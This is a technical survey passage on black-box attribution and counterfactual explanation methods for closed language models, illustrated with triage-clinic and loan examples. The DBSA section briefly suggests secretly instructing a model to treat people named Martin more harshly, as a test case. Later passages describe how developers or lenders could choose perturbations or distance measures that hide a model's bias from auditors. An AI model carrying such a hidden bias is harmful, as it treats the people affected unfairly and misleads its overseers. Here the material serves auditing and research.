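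The leave-one-out results may be the most useful to a clinic. The method came close to the other two throughout, with areas of 13.1 against 13.6 and 13.8 in one typical case. This suggests that redundancy was not a big problem in most of these documents, and that a clinic with a small budget could reasonably start with leave-one-out. But averages over hundreds of news articles are weak evidence of how well it would work for a particular patient who has described the same emergency in two ways.

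Splitting in stages can also make redundancy harder to find. For the larger models, the team used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split, even when it used C-LIME or L-SHAP for the finer scoring. If the chest pain and the arm pain were in separate sentences, both would score zero at the first stage, and MExGen might never split either one. The clinic could reduce this risk by also deleting sentences in pairs. Twenty sentences make 190 pairs, so getting ten answers for each pair would take 1,900 more calls.

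The four models in this comparison had between 306 million and 20 billion parameters. They are small and old compared with the models a clinic would buy in late 2026, and none of them wrote out long reasoning before answering. The team also ran MExGen on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, but didn't compare MExGen with PartitionSHAP on that model.

They then showed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company news articles with the important passages highlighted, alongside summaries by the smallest model. Participants compared highlights based on log-probabilities with those based on BERTScore, which uses only text. 57% said BERTScore better explained how the model had produced the summary, and 35% said log-probabilities did. Participants also preferred BERTScore, by 64% to 31%.

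The team suggests that text-only access may therefore sometimes involve no loss, but the study measured only how plausible the explanations seemed. Participants couldn't observe how the model had produced the summary, so they could only judge which highlights looked right. In the automated tests, explanations based on log-probabilities did well whichever scalarizer the team used to evaluate them, and the team recommends log-probabilities where they are available. The perturbation curves offer some reassurance to a clinic limited to text, but the survey doesn't.

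### Telling an effect from chance

So far the clinic's shares have been exactly 0.9 or 0.1. In practice, ten answers from a model that says "urgent" 90% of the time might include eight, nine or ten "urgent" ones. The standard deviation of the share, which measures how much it typically varies, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10) ≈ 0.09

Leave-one-out subtracts one such share from another, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.13. The patient's name could therefore easily score 0.1 or −0.1 even if it has no effect. Its Shapley value averages several comparisons, so it has a lower standard deviation of about 0.07.

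Randomness can also stop Shapley values from adding up to the correct total. The calculation adds the value of each combination in some places and subtracts it in others, and the total is correct only if these cancel out. Naudot and colleagues show that they may not cancel if the software queries the model again each time it needs the same combination. Storing the first result and reusing it solves this problem, but that result may be a fluke, so the scores can still be wrong even when they add up.

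Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, treat randomness as the main problem. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), compares whole collections of answers. It works through the prompt word by word:

1. Collect many answers to the original prompt. Their sample code collects 40.
2. Replace one word with a near neighbour, meaning a word of similar meaning. In their experiments, GPT-4 suggested the replacements, such as "accused" or "respondent" for "defendant".
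3. Collect the same number of answers to the changed prompt.
4. Use an embedding model to turn every answer into a list of numbers, so that two answers with the same meaning count as close even if the wording differs.
5. Measure how far the two collections are apart, and test whether chance could explain the gap.

The measure is called the *energy distance*:

E = 2 × (average distance between an old answer and a new one) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

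If the replacement has no effect, the old answers differ from the new ones about as much as answers within each group differ from one another, and E is close to zero. To test whether the real E could be due to chance, the software mixes all 80 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 40 and calculates E again. It repeats this 500 times. If only 2% of the random splits give an E as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. DBSA repeats the procedure with several neighbours of each word and averages the results.

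Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with two requests for legal advice. The answers to one depended most on the words describing the alleged crime, while the answers to the other were sensitive to the person's name, which had no bearing on the legal question. They say such a result could prompt further investigation. A law firm that saw it would want to try many names and check whether the advice got worse for some groups of people.

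The method's handling of names would also appeal to a lender or a clinic, but detecting small biases takes many answers. Suppose a model outputs "urgent" 90% of the time for one name and 80% for another. The clinic would need about 200 answers for each name to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With 40 per name, it would probably miss a bias that affects one patient in ten.

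The clinic also has to be careful with non-significant results. Rauba and colleagues ran DBSA on a note about a 45-year-old man with worsening breathlessness. None of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect, and they took this as confirmation that the model was stable. But the test may have had too few answers to detect an effect. Averaging across neighbours can also hide a single replacement that changes the advice. In a long prompt, false positives become likely, because testing 100 words at the 5% threshold will flag about five even if none of them matters.

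Replacing a word with a near neighbour also measures something different from deleting it. If "crushing" becomes "squeezing", the patient still has chest pain and the model will probably still answer "urgent". DBSA would give the word a low score, correctly showing that the exact wording didn't matter, but not whether the model relied on the chest pain. To test that, the clinic has to remove the symptom from the prompt.

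Rauba and colleagues don't compare DBSA with other methods on a benchmark. They say that the task is new and that there are no correct answers to compare with. Ordinary prompts do lack correct answers, but researchers could create a case with a known one. For example, they could secretly instruct a model to give harsher advice to anyone called Martin, then check whether DBSA detects the name's effect.

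Their experiments compared several models, mostly from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The word rankings for those two models had a correlation of only 0.14. This might show that DBSA can detect real differences between models, as the team thinks, but unreliable rankings would also produce low correlations. DBSA is also expensive. A 20-word message with three neighbours for each word and 40 answers to each version takes 2,440 calls, nearly 12 times as many as the clinic's leave-one-out test on 20 units.

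### Newer variations

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, combine a linear fit like LIME's with a measure of how far the model's output has moved. They use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly the least effort needed to turn one collection of word meanings into another. They apply the same kind of distance to the prompts, so that a version at distance δ from the original gets this weight in the fit:

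weight = exp(−(δ/σ)²)

The setting σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the prompt changes. A distance is never negative, so gSMILE's scores show how much removing a word changes the output but not in which direction. In the clinic's case, a word that pushed the model towards "urgent" could get the same score as one that pushed it towards "routine".

Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE on GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, and report that its attributions are reliable. But they measure "faithfulness" by checking whether attribution quality rises with the models' published benchmark scores. A method could pass that test by working better on stronger models, even if its attributions didn't accurately reflect what produced any particular output. Another measure compares gSMILE's scores with words that people marked as important, which tests plausibility.

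Other researchers have tried to improve the perturbations. Deleting words can leave broken sentences unlike anything a patient would write, and it can reverse their meaning, as when "no" is deleted from "no chest pain". *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write fluent alternatives, testing one hypothesis about the text at a time. It scored 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME on a measure of how well a method ranks important words above unimportant ones. It also often beat a method that uses the model's gradients.

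That is a large improvement, though Monteiro Paes and colleagues had found no measurable benefit when they used a small language model to fill the gaps left by deleted words. The results may differ because of the quality of the rewriting or because of the tasks. Fluent replacements can also add misleading information. If the rewriting model replaces "crushing chest pain" with "mild indigestion", the new message gives the clinic's model a reason to answer "routine". The change in the answer then reflects both the loss of the chest pain and the addition of the indigestion.

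Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that a developer could choose perturbations that conceal bad behaviour, because the scores depend so heavily on them. They suggest that someone other than the developer should run the tests and be allowed many queries. The refused borrower's lawyer, for instance, could ask an independent expert to choose which facts to change, if the lender supplied the prompt.

For organisations that handle many similar messages, cost may matter more than small gains in accuracy. The method by Rezaee and colleagues makes no further calls to the closed model after being trained on that model's responses. They tested it on GPT-4o mini and two open-weight models, and describe the quality of its attributions as competitive with other methods. They say it relies on observed patterns and doesn't prove cause, so it might link advice about an ambulance to the chest pain even if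 the model would have given the same advice without it. The clinic could use such a tool to pick out a few likely sentences, then delete them to check whether the advice changes.

*RoPE-LIME* cuts the cost in another way, by sending the closed model a single query and scoring its answer with a smaller open model.

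## Using an open model to explain a closed one

LIME often needs a thousand or more altered versions of a single input. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 examples this way takes 50,000 calls and costs more than $100 at OpenAI's prices, or about a fifth of a cent per call. At that rate, a clinic that receives 200 messages a day would pay $400 a day to explain the model's answers to all of them, and ten times as much if it collected ten answers to each altered version.

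Smaller models are far cheaper. In the price list that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, cost $0.07. Qwen also runs on a single consumer graphics card, with no charge per call. So the clinic could use Qwen as a *proxy model*, sending it the altered messages and treating the resulting scores as an explanation of the closed model's answer. Some papers call this a surrogate model, but unlike LIME's surrogate, which is a simple formula, it is a full language model.

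Using an open model to explain a closed one assumes that when the two give the same answer, they do so for the same reasons. Doctors often reach the same decision for different reasons. One may send a patient to hospital because of her swollen calf, and another because she is breathless. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to behave alike on similar inputs, but they accept that this won't always hold, so they test each proxy before using it.

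### Testing a proxy

The test uses a specific measure of *fidelity*. Write f for the closed model, z for an altered version of the message, and g for the formula that LIME has fitted:

fidelity = share of versions z for which g(z) = f(z)

LIME fits the formula g to the closed model's answers for a direct explanation, and to the proxy's answers for a proxy explanation. Liu and colleagues check both formulas against the closed model. If the direct formula predicts the closed model's answer for 900 of 1,000 versions of the input, its fidelity is 0.90. If the proxy's formula does so for 840, its fidelity is 0.84, which is 93% of the direct formula's.

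The user screens the proxy once for each task. For every test input on which the two models agree, the software calculates:

d = proxy fidelity − 0.9 × direct fidelity

Here d is 0.84 − 0.81 = 0.03. After each new input, the software computes a 95% confidence interval for the average of d. The proxy passes if the whole interval lies above zero and fails if the whole interval lies below. If neither happens within 50 inputs, the proxy fails. Checking the interval after every input makes a pass by chance more likely than it would be with a single 95% interval. In the experiments, though, nearly 99% of passes were correct, and in the exceptions the proxy had more than 89% of the direct fidelity.

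The user runs a second check on every new input. If the proxy and the closed model give the same answer, the user explains the proxy. If they differ, the user pays for the API calls needed to explain the closed model directly.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 12 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and open models with as few as half a billion parameters. The models judged the sentiment of 2,210 sentences, answered 1,321 multiple-choice questions in five school subjects, and wrote short answers to 200 factual questions. For GPT-4o, explanations from proxies kept over 90% of the fidelity of direct explanations, at 9.5% of the cost. On the multiple-choice questions, for example, formulas fitted to Qwen 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers 80.8% of the time, versus 88.0% for formulas fitted to GPT-4o itself.

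The 9.5% figure matches the results for proxies that run free on the user's own computer. For proxies that charge per call, the same calculation gives about 13%. The screen also needs direct explanations for comparison, so it can take up to 50,000 calls to the closed model, and someone with only 50 examples might save nothing. The screen usually seems to have stopped well before 50,000 calls. Explaining GPT-4o's answers to all 200 factual questions, including the screen, cost about as much as eight direct explanations.

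Predictions on hard questions were much more accurate when limited to cases where the two models agreed. In high school chemistry, formulas fitted to Qwen 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers 59% of the time over all questions, and 73% of the time where both models had chosen the same answer. Formulas fitted directly to GPT-4o reached 80%.

Liu and colleagues also used the explanations to edit prompts. They removed the worked examples that the explanations ranked as least important, for as long as GPT-4o kept 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, direct explanations let them remove 60% of the examples, proxy explanations 55%, and random deletion 46%. Proxy explanations therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that direct ones did. In another test, the team added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed those that the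 explanations marked as harmful. On the sentiment task, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with proxy explanations, 94.2% with direct ones and 87.1% with random deletion. These results are better evidence for proxies than the fidelity scores because they show how GPT-4o's performance changed when the team edited its prompt.

### Same answer, different reasons

Chlenski and colleagues tested whether one model's attributions can serve as a proxy for another's by directly comparing the attributions of 11 models. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage containing the relevant information.

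They scored each answer by its log-odds, log P(true) − log P(false), which requires only two log-probabilities, and some APIs return these. A sentence's attribution was the change in log-odds when they deleted that sentence.

The team compared models using r², the square of the correlation between their numbers. It ranges from 0, when there is no linear relationship, to 1, when a straight line predicts one model's numbers perfectly from the other's. The median over all pairs of models was .718 for answers but .451 for attributions to sentences. For attributions to single words it was .168, although the median for answers was still .719. The attribution figures were lower still when an open model was paired with one available only through an API, as a clinic would do, at .404 for sentences and .130 for words.

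To find the noise floor for the .451, the team shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, in questions where each model had given the same answer. The content no longer matched, but r² was still .175, mostly because deleting the question itself pushes any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage alone, the floor dropped to .017 while the real agreement dropped only to .404, so the models do share some of their reasons.

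The team ran every model five more times to estimate the *noise ceiling*, the highest r² that random variation between runs would allow. The ceiling was at least .913, so random variation explains almost none of the disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five runs, but they differed from its results two months earlier because the hosted model had changed. A proxy that passes a screen may therefore become a poor match after the hosted model changes.

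### Holding the correct answer fixed

The .718 correlation between models' log-odds is inflated, so comparing it with the .451 for their attributions doesn't quite show that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons for it. Most capable models give high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false". Any two such models will correlate strongly across all the questions, even if their confidence varies at random among the "true" questions and among the "false" ones. Attributions avoid most of this inflation because each one is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so most of the gap between the two groups cancels out.

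Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each group:

| Questions | Agreement on answers (r²) | Agreement on attributions (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | .498 | .428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | .407 | .429 |
| "True", and both models right | .214 | .559 |
| "False", and both models right | .197 | .508 |

When both models are right and the correct answer is the same, their log-odds differ only in confidence, and the models agree less on confidence than on which sentences matter. Agreement on answers is still a good way to choose a proxy. Across the 55 pairs of models, the rankings by agreement on answers and by agreement on attributions had a correlation of .94.

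### Looking inside the proxy

Researchers can also inspect an open proxy's activations and attention. The open models had very similar attention patterns, with a median r² of .904, but one model's attention barely predicted another's attributions, with an r² of about .002.

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a sentence is evidence for "true" or for "false", and a model can attend heavily to a sentence that doesn't change its answer. Even when direction was ignored, attention explained at most 14% of the variation in the size of each passage sentence's effect.

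The mathematics shows what else can differ. Let Δz be the change in the model's final internal state when a sentence is deleted, and v the direction that favours "true" over "false". The attribution is then:

Δℓ = (size of Δz) × (size of v) × cos(angle between Δz and v)

The open models agreed closely on the size of the change (.843) but much less on its angle to v (.201). Much of the agreement on size came from the instructions. Deleting part of them changes every model's internal state a lot but its answer very little. For passage sentences alone, agreement on size was .599. That size was still far more informative than attention, explaining 42.5% of the variation in how strongly a sentence affected another model's answer. A convincing attention map from a clinic's proxy is therefore not a reliable explanation of the closed model.

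### When a proxy finds the right sentence

Chlenski and colleagues also looked for the questions on which a proxy works well. They paired GPT-4o with Qwen 2.5 14B, its best open proxy, and measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on the most influential sentence in the passage. They call this measure *support*, and it requires no calls to the closed model.

In the third of questions with the most support, the sentence with the most influence on Qwen was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. For the high-support questions, a randomly chosen sentence would have matched GPT-4o's most influential one 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Results were similar for five other models accessed through APIs. On the same high-support questions, pairs of those models had the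 same most influential sentence about 78% of the time, so Qwen did about as well as a second API model would have.

Qwen's confidence could not replace support. A model can be sure of its answer without depending on any one sentence, especially when the answer is "false" because the passage never mentions something. Qwen answered "true" to more than four in five high-support questions, usually because a single sentence stated the answer. A proxy would therefore be much less helpful to someone investigating what a patient's message left out.

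Proxies were also poor at explaining mistakes they didn't share. When another model was wrong and Qwen made the same mistake, the two depended on the same sentence in 66% to 80% of high-support cases. When Qwen was right, they did so in only 40% to 49%. If the clinic's model returns "routine" for a patient with a blood clot and the proxy returns "urgent", the investigator can't reliably learn from the proxy why the closed model missed the clot.

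The team got worse results when it changed the instructions instead of the passage. It rewrote the system prompt in ten ways and recorded how each model's log-odds shifted on 400 questions from a different test. The average r² between models was only .092. A lender that wants to know how its lending policy affects a closed model should test the policy on that model.

### Reconciling the results

The two studies' results are compatible. Liu and colleagues' fidelity measures whether an explanation predicts the closed model's answers, while Chlenski and colleagues' r² measures whether two models respond to each deletion in the same direction and by similar amounts. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity and still name the wrong sentence.

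Imagine a long referral letter that mentions chest pain in one sentence and arm pain in another. Each sentence is missing, independently, from 5% of the altered versions. The closed model returns "routine" only when the chest pain is missing, and the proxy only when the arm pain is missing. They agree whenever both sentences are present or both are missing:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The proxy's explanation would attribute the answer to the arm pain, which has no effect on the closed model, yet its fidelity would still be 90.5%, high enough to pass the screen. LIME usually deletes much more of the text, which would reveal this proxy's error, but the same problem can arise whenever a model gives the same answer for most versions of the text.

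The studies also used different inputs. Liu and colleagues excluded proxies that failed the screen and inputs on which the models disagreed. Chlenski and colleagues' main figures include every pair of models and every question. When they kept only questions that both models got right, attribution agreement between open and API models rose from .404 to .531. Choosing suitable inputs therefore helps but doesn't remove the disagreement. An r² of .451 corresponds to a correlation of about .67, which is still useful, but it doesn't mean that 45% of explanations are correct.

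A proxy can sensibly be used to decide what to test. If a letter has 40 sentences, the clinic could use Qwen to find the five most influential, then delete them one at a time from the message it sends to the closed model. With ten answers per version, this takes 60 calls instead of 410, and the final scores come from the model that gave the answer. The clinic would still miss anything that affects only the closed model, such as the patient's name, so this isn't a safe way to look for bias.

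### Methods that need fewer calls

Other methods need even less from the closed model. *RoPE-LIME* needs only its original answer, and an open model (Qwen 8B in the experiments) then scores how likely that answer is as parts of the prompt are removed. The results show which parts of the prompt make the answer likely for Qwen. In a test on 50 questions, the method was better than gSMILE at finding words that people had marked as influential, but it scored only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The test measured plausibility and didn't check whether deleting those words would have changed the closed model's answer.

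The method by Rezaee and colleagues needs about 20,000 calls for training, or $40 at a fifth of a cent each, and none afterwards. They call it energy-based because its network gives a low score, or "energy", to prompts and responses that belong together. LIME uses 1,000 calls per prompt, so this method is cheaper for explaining more than 20 prompts, but the clinic would have to train it separately for each model and task.

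To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues asked two open models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They then had the models write new biographies, either from only the facts the method had selected or from the list without them, and checked whether each still implied the original sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, keeping the selected facts scored 0.11 higher than removing them for one model and 0.23 higher for the other. A text-only version of LIME did slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.25. For GPT-4o mini, they compared the method's choices with those of other language models, which tests plausibility.

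*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, which trains a readable classifier to imitate the closed model's labels. The classifier compares each sentence of a text with *prototypes*, typical sentences from the training data. In one example, a hotel guest's remark about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 towards "positive", so the remark adds 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87 to the score. The classifier adds up the sentences' scores to reach its answer.

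The closed model has to label only a few hundred texts, and 128 to 256 were often enough. Across four open models and four datasets, ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the model it imitated 89.6% of the time on average. Those tests also used word scores calculated from the models' gradients, which a closed model doesn't provide, but leaving them out lowered agreement by less than one percentage point. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini only on hotel reviews, where ProtoSurE did slightly better than the alternatives. Rudin's objection to fitted explanations applies here too, since ProtoSurE's answer differs from the model's in roughly one case in ten.

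Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, need only answers that the closed model has already given. They fit one formula to all of them:

prediction = F(G + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the known features)

G is the starting value before any features are known, fⱼ(xⱼ) is the score for feature j having the value xⱼ, and F turns the total into a probability. During training, the software hides features at random so that the formula works with partial information. A lender with a thousand past decisions could explain any of them without another call, whereas Rawal and colleagues say an explanation usually takes 500 calls with SHAP and 5,000 with LIME.

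The scores show what helps to predict the model's answer, which may not be what caused it. If people on certain streets tend to earn less, a borrower's address could get a large score even if the model used only her pay. In one example, a model gave a 30-year-old woman a 23.5% probability of diabetes. Rule of Thumb showed her age lowering that probability, while SHAP showed it raising it. Both can be right, because knowing that someone is 30 may lead an observer to expect a lower prediction even if changing only her age to 30 would raise it.

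Rule of Thumb can also include facts that the model never received, such as a borrower's ethnicity. This would help an auditor find out whether loan refusal rates differ by ethnicity, whatever the cause.

Rawal and colleagues also show that people can contest an explanation based on a mimic model by choosing a different mimic, which would be a serious weakness in court. If the lender used Qwen to explain a refusal, the borrower's expert could use Llama and get different reasons. EU law requires a description of the procedure actually applied to her data, and neither explanation would give one. This objection partly applies to Rule of Thumb, since its formula is also a stand-in for the model and someone else could fit a different one. Somebody still has to change the application and run the lender's own model again to find out what would have changed the decision.

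## Finding the smallest change that alters the answer

An attribution shows the nurse how much each part of a message affected the model's answer, whereas a counterfactual explanation shows what change to the message would have led the model to answer "routine".

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving explanations of this kind to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a man with an income of £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it with £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and argued that none of this requires knowing how the model works inside. The Court of Justice suggested a similar approach when it proposed varying CK's data.

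Their method looks for a changed input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures the size of the change. The first term penalises missing the wanted output, and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

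The answer depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues recommend:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much feature k normally varies between people. A €400 rise in monthly pay counts as 0.5 if applicants' pay typically differs from the median by €800, but as 4 if it typically differs by €100. The changes found with this formula also tend to involve only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

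To test it, they trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their entrance exam score, earlier grade average and race. One student had an exam score of 18.3 and a grade average of 2.7. With plain squared differences for d, the search raised his grade average to 8.4, far above anything a student could get. With the recommended formula, it kept his average the same and raised his exam score to 34.9.

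For the two black students in the example, the search also changed their race to white, so the network was using race. The explanations for the three white students did not include race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves out race is not evidence that the model ignored it.

The person who receives such an explanation doesn't need to understand the model's internals, but the search in these experiments relied on the model's gradients. A clinic with only API access can't compute those, so it has to look for x′ by sending changed messages and reading the answers.

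### What the nurse learns

In the clinic's message about chest pain and arm pain, either symptom alone was enough to make the model answer "urgent" nine times in ten. Suppose the clinic counts the answer as flipped when fewer than half of the repeats are "urgent". No single deletion flips the answer, but deleting both symptoms does. Deleting the patient's name as well would also flip it, but that extra deletion is unnecessary.

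*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that is *causal*, meaning that changing the set changes the decision, and *irreducible*, meaning that changing only part of it doesn't. The two symptoms together meet both conditions.

If the model had needed both symptoms to answer "urgent", each symptom would have been a counterfactual explanation by itself. Both Shapley values are 0.4 in either case, so the nurse can't use them to tell the two cases apart. This matters if he rings the patient and learns that her arm aches because she moved house at the weekend. The chest pain still supports the answer if either symptom is enough, but if the model needed both, its answer depended on an ache that turned out to be harmless.

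A part with a high score may not affect the decision at all. In an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, adapted here to lending, a system refuses a loan whenever this risk score is at least 1:

score = a + b + 10ac + 10bc

Each letter is 1 if that fact is in the application and 0 if it isn't. With all three present, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for a, 6 for b and 10 for c. But c never changes the decision, because it adds to the score only when a or b is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1, which is enough for refusal. A borrower who changed c because it had the highest value would be refused again. The only counterfactual explanation is a and b together.

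Counterfactuals also miss influences that are too weak to change the answer. If the patient's name lowered the share of "urgent" answers from 90% to 70%, "urgent" would still be the most common answer, so the name might never appear in an explanation. A bias of that size would matter a great deal across thousands of patients.

### Why text makes this harder

A change in meaning has no obvious unit, unlike a change in pay, which can be measured in euros. "I took 5 tablets" and "I took 50 tablets" differ by one character but describe very different doses, while rewording a whole message can leave its meaning unchanged. Some researchers count the words that changed. Others compare embeddings of the two versions. *iFlip* (2026), which refines counterfactual texts over several rounds, does this too. Neither measure is reliable for a case like the tablets.

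The changed text also has to be something a patient might write. Wachter and colleagues point out that their method closely resembles the search for *adversarial perturbations*, barely visible changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. A garbled message could likewise change the clinic model's answer, but the nurse would learn nothing from it about real messages. To avoid this, *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) hides a few words and has a second language model fill the gap.

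They also had to decide when one free-text answer counts as different from another. One of their tests uses a model to estimate whether the new answer contradicts the old one, and another checks whether the new answer is less helpful. On two Llama models, the main search found a counterfactual for 58% to 79% of prompts with the contradiction test, and for 88% to 95% with the helpfulness test. So whether the search finds an explanation depends partly on what the user counts as different. The successful edits weren't always small. With the contradiction test, they changed between a fifth and a third of the prompt on average.

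Testing every deletion of up to three sentences from a 20-sentence message, with ten answers per version, would take 13,500 calls. Luss and colleagues describe a search that needs fewer calls. It changes each part in turn, keeps the change with the most effect and repeats this on the remaining parts. For 20 sentences, that takes at most 210 versions, or 2,100 calls at ten answers each.

When parts of a message are redundant, this search can delete more than it needs to. With the clinic's message, the software might delete the name first and end up with all three parts in its explanation. The clinic can fix this by putting each part back in turn and checking whether the answer stays flipped. It could also ask a model to suggest the edit, but it would have to test the suggestion. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), only 36% of the minimal edits that models proposed for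 one dataset changed their answers.

### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, designed a search for models that write long answers and vary from run to run. It looks for the parts of a prompt that cause the output to have some characteristic, such as toxic language. The clinic could use it to find out why a model recommends emergency care. It works like this:

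1. Send the prompt several times. A separate classifier judges each output, and the software combines the judgments into one score, such as the share of outputs that are toxic.
2. Compare the score with a threshold that the user has chosen. If it isn't above the threshold, there is nothing to explain.
3. Replace one word or sentence with underscores, collect the same number of outputs and score them. Do this for every part. If hiding one part brings the score down to the threshold, that part is an explanation.
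4. Try combinations of the remaining parts, smallest first. Among combinations of equal size, start with the parts that lowered the score most. When one works, skip every larger combination that contains it.
5. Stop after finding five explanations or after 60 seconds.

The underscores show the model that something is missing, which a plain deletion wouldn't. For the clinic's message, step 3 would find nothing, and step 4 would find one of the three possible pairs, chest pain and arm pain.

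The user's choice of score matters as much as the search. Goethals and colleagues asked GPT-2, an early language model, for "a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories were negative on average, but when the word "horrible" was removed from the prompt, the average became positive, so the word explained the negative average. Many of the stories generated without the word were still negative, though. A user who wanted almost no negative stories would have needed a different explanation, which might not have existed.

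The main experiments used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. The models wrote news stories from real headlines, and a classifier judged whether each story leaned right. Hiding a single word was usually enough to bring the share of right-leaning stories down to half or less. For one headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, eight of OLMo's ten stories leaned right. Hiding "Trump" reduced that number to zero, and even hiding "to" reduced it to one.

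Some such results will be flukes, because each test used only ten stories. Suppose a headline produces right-leaning stories 70% of the time. Removing a word that has no effect would still seem to lower the count to five or fewer in 15% of tests. A 15-word headline would therefore produce about two false explanations on average. The risk almost disappears with 100 stories per test. It is also tiny when the original rate is 90%, so this method is much more reliable for the clinic's clear-cut message than for a borderline one.

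Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from eight to one, though. Given a headline with a gap, a small model may write something other than a normal news story, which the classifier then doesn't mark as right-leaning. If so, the explanation correctly describes the effect of the underscores but is little evidence of how the word "to" affects the output.

A follow-up test gives better evidence that the words the method identifies affect the model's output. Goethals and colleagues took 100 new headlines containing many of the 20 words that appeared most consistently in OLMo's explanations. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for random ones. When the team replaced those words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the figure dropped to 31.4%.

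The other two case studies gave weaker results. When the team built new prompts from words in the toxicity explanations, 3.0% of outputs were toxic, compared with 2.3% when it used random words from the offending prompts. That difference could easily be due to chance. In the third study, the explanations were whole sentences that made stories negative. Paraphrasing those sentences lowered the average negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31.

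The method also can't explain an answer that the model would give whatever the prompt said. This seriously limits an investigator who wants to know why the clinic's model answered "routine" for a woman with a blood clot. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that the explanation for a default decision is often just that there wasn't enough evidence for a different one. Hiding more of her message is unlikely to help, so the investigator would have to add symptoms and see which ones produce "urgent", with no limit to what he could add.

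### Explaining the model and advising the person

The refused borrower in Ireland would probably have got her loan if she had earned €2,700 a month, or if she had paid both phone bills. Each counterfactual changes one fact, so neither is clearly smaller. But the first suggests that she can't afford the loan, and the second that she is unreliable. If the lender mentions only one, it misleads her even though what it says is accurate.

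The lender might choose the explanation that serves its own interests. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model would approve her loan if she were a man earning €28,000. It would also approve it if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were a year older. If the lender counts changed facts, the explanation that reveals the role of gender is the smaller change, with two facts against three. If it scales every fact from 0 to 1 and measures the distance, the other explanation is smaller, at 1.025 against 1.044. Both measures are respectable, so a lender that picks one after seeing the results can hide the role of gender.

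Hinns and colleagues found that auditors can rarely detect such cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures, which would require the lender to choose its measure before running the search. Giving people several explanations, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, would also help. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that lenders may resist this because enough explanations would reveal the model.

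An accurate explanation is useless as advice if it is based on something the person can't change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack but wouldn't have warned him if he were a woman. Their search lets the user assign a penalty to each change, and an infinite penalty for changing sex would remove this explanation and leave ones about his habits. That is sensible for a doctor advising a patient, but if a lender did the same, borrowers would never learn from its letters that it treated women differently. The search should exclude facts a borrower can't change if she wants to reapply, but include them if she wants to contest a refusal.

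Even when the borrower can change a fact, doing so may not produce the promised result. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, observe that a counterfactual describes where people need to end up but not how to get there. The borrower can't go back and pay last year's phone bills. She could find a job that pays €2,700, but then she would have been in it for a few weeks instead of eight months. The lender tested higher pay with eight months in the job, so it doesn't know what the model would do with her new application. Barocas and colleagues use almost the same case to show that one action can change several features at once.

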